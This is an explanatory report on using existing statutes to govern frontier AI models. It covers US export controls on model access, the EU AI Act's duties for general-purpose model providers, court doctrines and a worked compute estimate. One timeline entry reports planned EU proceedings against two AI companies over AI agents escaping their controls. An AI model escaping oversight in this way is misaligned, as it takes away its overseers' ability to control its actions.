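# Governing frontier AI through existing law: applying and implementing enacted statutes

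## The laws, regulators and models involved

Governing frontier AI through existing law means that government bodies use powers they already have under enacted law to govern the most capable AI models. These powers, called existing authorities, can come from statutes about AI or from statutes that predate modern AI.

The United States and the European Union both used such powers in the summer of 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers sending sensitive goods and know-how abroad, to require the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its commercial models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown called the step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Seven weeks later the European Commission, the EU's executive, began enforcing the AI Act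 against the makers of such models, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU had written that law with general AI models in mind, and companies had two years between its entry into force and the start of those enforcement powers. Anthropic had no such notice of the US requirement; it received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

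*Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, recommends relying on existing legal powers as the most effective approach in the near term. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a survey from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes, in short, that the US government could not use such powers to build a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier models. The two views are compatible, since the best powers available may still leave large gaps.

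### Statutes, rules, guidance and orders

The law reaches a company through four kinds of text, and they differ in whom they bind.

| Kind of text | EU example | US example | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The AI Act | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Everyone within its scope |
| Delegated rule | A Commission act changing the AI Act's computing threshold | The Export Administration Regulations | Everyone within its scope, and the agency too |
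| Guidance | The Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers | An agency's statement of its enforcement policy | As a rule, nobody |
| Individual order | A Commission decision addressed to one company | A letter telling one exporter that it needs a licence | The party it names |

The two main kinds of EU statute are regulations and directives. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state. A directive requires member states to achieve a stated result by passing their own laws, generally within two years, and companies then follow those national laws.

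Delegated rules let an executive body fill in or update details that legislators would struggle to keep current. In the European Union, the Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, can allow the Commission to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. The law must set the aims, scope and duration of that power, and the Parliament and the Council may revoke it, according to the Commission's guide *Types of EU law*. In the United States, Congress delegates the power to agencies. An agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and waits at least 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021). Military and foreign-affairs functions are among the exceptions, and export rules can take effect much faster. The Commerce Department's export bureau released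 a major rule on AI chips on 16 November 2026, to take effect three days later, with comments open until January, as the National Law Review reported in *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Guidance is a regulator's published reading of a law, or of how it means to enforce one. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding, but the Commission says they will guide enforcement. A company that departs from them breaks no law by doing so, but it knows which reading the Commission will start from. American courts have had trouble with documents that are partly binding in this way, and what the recipients must do counts for more than the label. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to review an Environmental Protection Agency document on mining permits because the state authorities who received it were free to ignore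 it. The same court did review another of the agency's documents, on air monitoring, despite its standard disclaimer, because state authorities had to act on it.

An individual order applies the law to a named party. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024), an order binds only the parties to it, whereas a rule binds the affected public. Orders can therefore be quick and private. With the "is-informed" letter, the American example in the table, the export bureau can confidentially notify one company that it now needs a licence for a stated export. Congress's fast-track procedure for overturning agency rules, including guidance, does not cover orders.

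### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Each law that regulates such models defines them differently, often under another name. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, compares several definitions. The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many systems. It places extra duties on those with "systemic risk", meaning high-impact capabilities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the term "dual-use foundation model". Lawmakers single these models out partly because developers cannot reliably predict what the models will be able to do, sometimes even after finishing them.

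Both texts set thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, though the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The executive order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for general-purpose models, based on compute alone. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have met the European presumption but would not have triggered the American reporting duty.

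Small drafting choices considerably affect which models a law covers. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, changed its definition of covered models during drafting. The May version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations *or* with performance similar to what that much compute achieved in 2024, so a capable model trained with less compute would still have counted. The final version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations *and* at a cost of over $100 million, so models would have fallen outside its scope as computing prices dropped.

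Compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training starts and so learn early whether a law will apply. But it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, so over time a fixed threshold in a statute tends to miss more of the capabilities it was meant to cover.

### Weights and API access

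A trained model consists of its weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and an architecture that determines how the computer combines them. Anyone who has both and enough hardware can run, modify and share the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

API access gives the user much less. The user sends a request over the internet to servers that the developer controls and receives an answer. As the *Harvard Law Review* essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) points out, the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them or switch the service off, which is how Anthropic could withdraw two models from all its customers at once. However, somebody without the weights can still copy some of a model's capability through distillation, which involves sending the model a huge number of questions and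 training a second model on the answers.

A law that covers a model's weights may not cover remote access to the model. In January 2025 the US export bureau created a licence requirement for exporting the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted weights that a developer had already published. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) reports that the bureau believed no existing model yet met the test. In three advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote use of software was not an export, provided no technology or source code was transferred. The June 2026 order was therefore a large step, because it treated API access as something the government could license.

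### Developer, model, product, use or hardware

AI rules have five main possible targets. The choice of target determines whom the regulator can hold responsible and how early it can step in.

Rules on developers can apply before there is a model to inspect. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" the models it covered. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the government broad power to collect information from industry. The difficulty is deciding which companies are worth regulating this way.

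The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models puts duties on the provider, the company that develops a model and offers it under its own name. This is the party that knows the model best. Most of the duties begin when the provider places the model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. The provider must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Because most duties begin at that point, it is unclear how the chapter applies to models that a company builds and runs only internally.

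One model can end up inside thousands of products, many of them from downstream providers, companies that build AI systems on a model that is often somebody else's. Product rules address the particular dangers of a finished product. The AI Act has such rules for AI in medical devices, and older laws can also be applied to AI products. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of the platform X over its Grok tool under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after manipulated sexual images appeared there. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) cites the investigation as an example of the Commission using other digital laws on generative AI. But a product rule may do little about a flaw that every product inherits from the same model.

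A rule on use forbids or licenses a purpose, whatever the technology. The AI Act bans systems that manipulate people harmfully or score them unfairly. American export regulations require a licence for an otherwise uncontrolled item if the exporter knows that it will go into missiles or chemical weapons. Such rules stay useful as technology changes because they don't need to define a frontier model, but they work only if someone knows or finds out what the user is doing.

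Advanced chips are the most tangible target because officials can count them and stop them at a border. But officials can learn little from a chip about what its owner will train on it, and companies can use chips they don't own. The November 2026 rule addresses this second problem by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or certain other countries. The rule also formally removed the 2025 control on model weights, as the law firm Holland & Knight reported in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so America's written export rules have for now moved away from models and towards chips.

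### The bodies that hold the powers

The European Commission proposes EU laws and enforces some of them itself. Its AI Office has sole authority over the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to Marcelin (2026) in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. A 2026 package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, extended the office's supervision to certain AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and to systems within the largest online platforms and search engines, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office.

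National authorities supervise most other AI systems. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on sale, and a notifying authority, which designates the bodies that assess high-risk systems before they go on sale. By March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 states, which suggests that much of the AI Act outside the AI Office's remit still had no one ready to enforce it. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the AI systems that EU institutions use.

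No US agency has a general mandate over AI models comparable to the AI Office's. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology with military uses. It writes the regulations, keeps a list of more than 3,000 controlled items and issues the licences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive business practices. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, bring cases under state consumer law and, in states that have passed them, AI laws.

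Courts decide whether these bodies have exceeded their powers. The EU's courts in Luxembourg can annul Commission decisions. In the United States, judges used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*. Judges now interpret statutes independently, so an agency that reads an old law to cover AI has to persuade a court that its reading is correct.

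### Dates from August 2024 to December 2026

- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force, with what the European Commission calls a staggered entry into application.
- 13 January 2025: BIS releases its rule on AI chips and model weights.
- 13 May 2025: BIS, under the new administration, announces that it is rescinding that rule.
- 10 July 2025: Independent experts deliver a voluntary code of practice for model providers to the Commission, as the European Office of Cyprus relays in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.
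- 18 July 2025: The Commission publishes its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.
- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 19 November 2025: The Commission proposes the AI Omnibus.
- 15 January 2026: BIS changes how it reviews applications to export certain chips, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
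- January 2026: The Commission opens its investigation of X over Grok.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump issues an executive order that sets up voluntary cooperation with AI companies on releasing frontier models.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 26 June 2026: The department exempts certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.
- 30 June 2026: The department lifts the requirement for both models, in a letter that Cybersecurity News quotes in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).
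- 27 July 2026: The AI Omnibus enters into force.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers begin.
- 29 August 2026: The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: The new BIS rule on remote access to chips takes effect.
- 2 December 2026: The EU's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material begins to apply.
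- December 2026: Bloomberg reports, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies.

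## How to test whether an existing power reaches a frontier model

A law that predates large AI models can still apply to one if its definitions, triggers and remedies fit. A regulator planning to use such a law has to check the fit, and so does a company that has just received an order under it. Seven questions cover most of this check. Their order matters because a clear "no" to any of the first four usually ends the inquiry, while problems with procedure or staff can often be fixed with money and time.

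1. What does the statute cover? The answer lies in the definitions. It helps to name the exact thing the regulator wants to control (the weights, remote access, the training run, the outputs, the data centre), since a statute may cover one of these and miss the rest.
2. Whom does it bind? The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, for example, reviews foreign investments in American companies. A developer that raises all its money at home never comes before it.
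3. What event triggers it? This may be a sale, an export, a disclosure or a presidential proclamation. If the danger lies in releasing the model, a trigger that follows the release comes too late.
4. What may the regulator then order? A power to demand a report is not a power to stop a release.
5. What procedure must the regulator follow? An official can send a letter in a day, while a rule that needs public comment can take many months. A regulator that skips a required step may lose in court even if it read the statute correctly.
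6. Does the regulator have the staff and the evidence? CSET named in-house talent and reliable safety tests as problems common to agencies across the federal government. The health department, which controls access to dangerous pathogens, might manage to oversee AI models built for gene editing, but according to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* it lacks the resources and expertise to regulate frontier models in general.
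7. How would a court review the decision? An agency may answer the first six questions to its own satisfaction and still lose, because American judges now read the statute for themselves.

### The Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act is worth testing because a frontier model might one day help somebody build a nuclear weapon. Congress passed the original version in 1946 to continue the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on atomic information, according to Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* (2002). The Act protects a category of information called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* reproduces the definition, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy.

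The object is already a poor fit, because Restricted Data is information and a general-purpose model is a tool that might produce some of it. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* defines "design" as specifications, plans, drawings and the research data behind them, which describes what a weapons laboratory keeps on file. Unless a model absorbed real weapons secrets in training, the argument for applying the Act has to be that the model could work out Restricted Data from public sources. Even then, the Act would cover only nuclear dangers and not a model's expertise in cyberattacks.

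The Act applies to anyone who has the data, lawfully or not, but its trigger is hard to meet. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, it is a crime to communicate the data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, punishable by up to life imprisonment, or with "reason to believe" that somebody will use it that way, punishable by up to ten years. A company that releases a model for programmers and office workers has no such intent, and prosecutors would struggle to show beforehand that it had reason to believe somebody would use the data that way. The federal ban on biological weapons has a similar weakness. It covers people who knowingly assist in making them, and the Institute for Law & AI's memo found no precedent for using it to stop the release of a general-purpose technology.

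The Atomic Energy Act could, in theory, support a licensing scheme for AI models. The Energy Department already issues permits for access to Restricted Data, and the Attorney General can ask a court to stop acts that the department believes will violate the Act. The department could therefore issue a regulation declaring that models that fail certain safety criteria are likely to be capable of producing Restricted Data and so need a permit. Each step would be open to legal challenge, and the memo judged the whole idea "somewhat unlikely". The Act may be more useful as a template for new legislation. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats it as a precedent for a law that would let the government classify sensitive AI research.

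### Section 606(c) of the Communications Act

To use section 606(c), the President need only proclaim a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or "other national emergency", a term the statute does not define. The President may then close certain equipment, have it removed, or hand it to a government department to run, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*.

The power to close or seize equipment is hard to apply to a data centre. It covers radio stations and devices that can emit radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Computers emit some radiation in that band, so one can argue that a data centre qualifies, especially if it runs AI that helps with navigation. But Congress wrote the wording in 1951 to deal with radio facilities that an enemy might use to navigate, and a judge who read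 it with that purpose in mind would be unlikely to apply it to servers. The next subsection, on wire communications, is a closer match for services that people reach over cables, but its condition is much harder to meet because it requires an actual or threatened war.

Even if a court accepted the data centre as a device, the available orders would suit the purpose badly, because the section contains nothing about testing, reporting on or licensing a model. The President may also suspend or amend the communications regulator's rules for any device that emits radiation, but only in ways the regulator lawfully could. If the government takes over a facility, it must pay just compensation. An owner who rejects the President's figure receives 75 per cent of it and can sue for the rest of the just compensation. A company that disobeys faces a fine of at most $5,000, unless it meant to harm the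 United States or help a foreign nation. Individuals face a more serious threat, because they risk a year in prison.

Staffing is also a problem, because the President has delegated these powers to the director of the White House science office, which advises on policy and does not run data centres. Nobody appears to have used section 606(c) against AI. The memo states that nobody has ever used it at all, but the notes in the Code list a December 1941 order on the use and control of radio stations.

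### How American judges read old statutes

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 U.S. Supreme Court decision, a judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question at issue. If it had not, the judge had to defer to the agency's reading of the statute if it was permissible, even if the judge thought another reading was better. The Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The majority held that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, requires courts to decide all relevant questions of law themselves.

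A court can still find an agency's reading of a law persuasive, and will give it more weight if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law, reasoned it through and has kept to it since. Hardly any reading that applies an old law to frontier models can meet all three conditions. If a challenge to the June 2026 letter had reached the merits, the Commerce Department would have struggled to present its view of remote access as settled, because the export bureau had issued earlier opinions to the contrary.

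Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion. A court then decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. A regulator is therefore much safer relying on an open-ended power that Congress plainly meant to give than on an ingenious reading of an undefined word.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must also point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court has held that permission to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not allow the cancellation of $430 billion of debt, and that the phrase "best system of emission reduction" did not allow the environmental regulator to move the whole country off coal. An agency that demanded information from a few AI companies would be claiming a modest power by comparison. Mark and Scher conclude that a national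 licensing system for frontier models, a much larger claim, would need a new statute.

### The ruling on emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 was the most important emergency statute in the 2024 debate about AI. It lets the President investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Biden administration relied on it to propose a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who might be training a dangerous model.

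President Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs. He read the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the text, as permitting tariffs on any product from any country at any rate. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six to three that IEEPA authorises no tariffs. The majority noted that none of the nine verbs the statute uses to grant powers concerns raising money, that Congress names duties expressly when it wants to delegate them, and that no president had found this power in the law in half a century.

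The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied it and refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. The three dissenters, led on this point by Justice Kavanaugh, would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs. So no majority has decided whether the doctrine applies to an emergency power over foreign trade.

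Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) nonetheless suggests that challengers can now raise the major questions doctrine against sanctions and export restrictions, and that they should gather evidence that the asserted power is new. This is sensible advice for litigators, but an AI case would be harder to win than the tariff case was. The three justices relied heavily on Congress's exclusive power to tax, and they left open how they would treat other powers that touch foreign affairs. The text of IEEPA also plainly allows the government to prohibit transactions with foreigners. On this reasoning, a licence requirement for foreign users of a model would be much easier to defend than a licence fee.

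IEEPA also exempts personal communications and "informational materials", and the Institute for Law & AI found it unclear whether sending model weights abroad would fall under those exemptions.

The tariff case also shows how little a court victory may change. By the time of the ruling the government had collected an estimated $170 billion, and the justices did not say how importers would get it back. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reported that within hours the President had announced a new import surcharge of 10 per cent under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section is narrower than the power the administration had claimed, but it expressly allows surcharges of up to 15 per cent, for up to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

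### Free speech claims about code and outputs

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that block speech before it happens. If a model counts as speech, requiring a licence before its release looks like a prior restraint.

In the leading case, from the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A federal district court agreed that his source code was speech and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint. On appeal, the judges distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court and is not binding precedent, so the question of whether source code is speech remains open.

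Model weights resemble object code more than source code because people can't read them. This is why both the Institute for Law & AI and Mark and Scher think the government has a better chance of restricting weights than other software. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms and text that people produce with a model's help, but not to give the model itself speech rights. Users who write with the model, as well as its developer, might then bring claims against a ban on API access.

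The type of restriction also matters. Mark and Scher expect that courts would accept a licensing system with proper procedural safeguards, even if models enjoy some protection. But a court would presume that classifying AI research is unconstitutional unless the government showed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Export regulations have so far mostly avoided the constitutional problem by exempting published information, but this also lets a developer exempt its weights by publishing them. The June 2026 letter might have tested some of this, but the Commerce Department lifted the requirement after 18 days, which left a court little time to rule.

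### Three surveys from 2024

Three groups surveyed existing American powers over AI in 2024, each with a different starting point. The Institute for Law & AI started with a goal, a complete system for tracking and licensing advanced chips and the creation and release of frontier models. It reviewed every statute that might contribute, and its short answer to whether existing law could provide the complete system was "no". Its memo has eleven sections, ordered from the most useful power to the least. The Defense Production Act comes first and export controls second, followed by emergency powers, funding conditions and consumer protection. The institute deliberately included far-fetched candidates and gave each candidate a rough likelihood of use, but declined to estimate how any would fare in court because too much would depend on the details.

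CSET's researchers started with an industry, transport, then narrowed it to commercial aviation and picked two uses of AI there, air traffic control and systems on board aircraft. They identified the responsible agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, found the offices and legal powers that applied, and looked for gaps. They found that the agency had most of the authority it needed, but that its rules on software assurance, testing, pilot licensing and cybersecurity needed updating. An official can also start with an agency and list the uses of AI within its field.

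The Center for American Progress' *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, written with the policy group Governing for Impact, began with agencies, covering the White House, the labour and education departments, and the housing and financial regulators. It made more than 80 recommendations. The government had asked agencies for a similar inventory in 2020, but apparently only the health department replied in detail. The survey appeared shortly before *Loper Bright* and warned that *Chevron* would probably fall. It acknowledged that it had not analysed the litigation risk of its recommendations, so anyone who uses its list today has to assess that risk.

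These differences in method explain most of the differences in tone. Asking whether the aviation regulator can deal with AI in a cockpit will usually produce a yes, because Congress has already given it authority over cockpits. CSET conceded that some general chatbots may not fall neatly under any agency, and the Institute for Law & AI wanted to license the frontier models behind such chatbots. The optimistic and pessimistic findings therefore concern different things, and the memo is the better guide for frontier models.

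The memo's forecasts have a mixed record. The clearest success is its prediction that export controls would be put to new uses "in the near future". The January 2025 rule on model weights and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic were both such uses. The memo had also described "is-informed" letters as a fast way to apply the controls. It said that section 606(c) and the Atomic Energy Act were unlikely to be used, and the June 2026 restrictions relied on neither.

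The forecast that the Defense Production Act was "reasonably likely" to see further use is harder to score, because the reporting programme that prompted the forecast lost its basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The memo listed IEEPA as already in use because of the proposed rule for cloud companies. The US government later pursued a similar aim through the export rule of November 2026.

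### Old powers or a new law

Speed is the strongest argument for using existing powers. CSET points out that a new AI agency would take years to fund and staff, while companies are already putting AI into their operations. Anthropic switched off two models on the day it received a letter, sooner than a new statute could have been drafted and passed.

The critics reply that the speed made the process less fair. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the events of June 2026 as a "de facto" licensing scheme. That month, the administration restricted Anthropic's models with a binding order but only asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. A regulator with a published procedure would have to justify that difference. ARI wants a defined process for restricting or pausing a model, with penalties that do not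 depend on political whims. The department soon relaxed the June order and then lifted it, which a defender could cite as evidence of flexibility. But a company cannot plan around that kind of flexibility, and the next developer cannot learn from the quick reversal what to do differently.

Supporters also argue that existing powers are already legitimate because Congress enacted them. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". This argument is right where an AI product does something that a law already forbids, but it gives much less support to an agency that finds a licensing power in a statute about something else. The Institute for Law & AI, which searched for such powers, wrote that the executive should not normally create a licensing programme for a transformative technology without Congress.

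The argument that existing regulators have the relevant expertise is weaker for frontier models than for most other uses of AI. CSET argues that it is easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about aviation. That seems true of aviation, but a frontier model does not belong to a single industry whose regulators already understand it. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that technical expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies, and that voluntary information-sharing will probably be insufficient as those companies come to have more to lose from openness.

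The deepest disagreement is over how much existing law leaves uncovered. The International Center for Law & Economics holds that technology-neutral statutes already address most harms from AI. It argues that special rules for such a young technology would ban useful things and miss harmful ones, and that small firms would struggle most with the compliance costs. ARI counters that no current American law, including the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It says all three top AI companies have retreated from their own safety promises, or found ways around them, within two years.

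Both claims can be true. Most harms from AI are frauds, faulty products and unfair decisions, which the law can already address after they happen. ARI is worried about rare and very large harms, for which a remedy afterwards does little good. People who think such harms are likely will want a duty that applies before release, and no law in the three surveys imposes one on every developer.

Few people in this dispute want only existing law or only new legislation. The Center for American Progress called for new legislation in the same report that listed its 80 uses of old statutes. Corrigan and Daniels, two CSET authors, want agencies to work out what they can already do and then ask for targeted powers to fill the gaps. ARI goes further and wants mandatory standards that developers do not write alone, testing before release, and independent checks, which the government would carry out until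 a private market for them exists.

A new statute would settle little beyond whether the regulator has authority. Mark and Scher, who favour licensing, warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI even after Congress has acted. Developers could still bring First Amendment claims, and the regulator would have to hire people who can test a frontier model.

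## Deciding which models the EU AI Act covers

To determine whether the AI Act's duties for model providers apply, a company has to work through several classifications in order. It must first establish that it has a general-purpose AI model, that it is the provider, and that it has placed the model on the EU market. It can then check whether the open-source exemption applies and whether the model carries systemic risk. The example here is an imaginary text model that an American company trains with 4 × 10¹¹ (400 billion) parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, on 1.5 × 10¹³ (15 trillion) tokens, which are words and pieces of words.

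### The general-purpose test

Article 3(63) requires a general-purpose AI model to display "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks, but gives no way to measure either. Recital 98, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data by having it predict missing parts of the data (self-supervision).

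The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) base a simpler indicator on the recital. A model probably qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Computer code counts as text. The Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It treated 10²³ FLOP as typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data, but the relationship is only approximate. One of its eight reference models has 3.8 billion parameters but used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold.

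The Commission recognizes that the indicator can misclassify models in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the indicator but is not general-purpose if it can do nothing else. A model that does not meet the indicator can still qualify as general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it is general and competent at a wide range of tasks.

To apply the indicator, the company has to estimate its training compute. Most language models are transformers, and in a "dense" transformer every parameter helps to process every token. For such models the guidelines give an approximation:

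C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six arises because a computer performs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. For the imaginary model:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The result is 360 times the indicator, and the model generates text, so it is almost certainly general-purpose. Its size is realistic, since *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in a German online magazine, reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

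The company can check its estimate against its hardware records by multiplying together the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For one reference model, the European Commission assumed chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. On those assumptions, the imaginary model would need about 20 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for six weeks. The Commission accepts any method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent.

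### Provider and market

Under Article 3(3), a company that hires a contractor to train its model is still the provider if it places the model on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's online repository is also the provider. For a consortium, the coordinator is usually the provider.

The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include the first time anyone in the EU can download a model, reach it through an API or cloud service, or use it in a chatbot or mobile app. The Commission also includes a model that a company uses only in an internal process, if that process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The company's location makes no difference, so an American developer becomes subject to the Act when it opens its chatbot to people in the EU.

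A model can also reach the EU indirectly. Suppose the American company supplies its model only to a Brazilian firm, which builds an app on it and sells the app in Spain. The Commission would treat the model as placed on the EU market and the American company as its provider, unless that company had clearly and unequivocally excluded use of the model in the EU. If it had, the Brazilian firm would become the provider and would have to supply documentation for a model it did not train. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the Act, says the recitals support covering models that arrive this way, but notes that this has not yet been confirmed in practice.

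### The open-source exemption

A provider that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to downstream providers and, if it is based outside the EU, appointing a representative in the EU. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because releasing a model openly reveals little about its training data or the provider's copyright compliance. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so it mainly benefits providers of models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

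The conditions for an open model are stricter than the everyday meaning of "open". The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require a further licence above a certain number of users. It accepts requirements to credit the author and proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

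The provider may not make money from access either. Offering the model free to academics but charging businesses disqualifies it, and so does hosting it only on the provider's own website with paid advertising. Collecting users' personal data also disqualifies the model, unless the provider collects it purely for security and without commercial gain. The provider may charge for optional support.

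### Systemic risk and the 10²⁵ presumption

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The imaginary model is well over that threshold, and would be even if its true figure were 30 per cent lower, at about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

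"Cumulative" means that the company must keep counting compute after the main training run. The European Commission wants providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. That covers later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including discarded samples. If a company generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out compute used for safety tests and failed experiments.

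It may also leave out the compute used to train a larger "parent" model from which it distilled this one, though the compute used to generate the training examples would count. This omission is substantial because a developer could spend 10²⁶ FLOP on a parent that it never releases and pass much of the parent's ability to a smaller model whose count stays below the presumption's threshold.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

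Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Large training runs need planning and reserved chips, so the Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the main run starts. The American company would know from its plan that it would reach 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its two weeks could run out before it had trained anything. Its notice must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the company estimated it. A company that expects to stay below the threshold must monitor its compute use and notify the Commission if the forecast changes.

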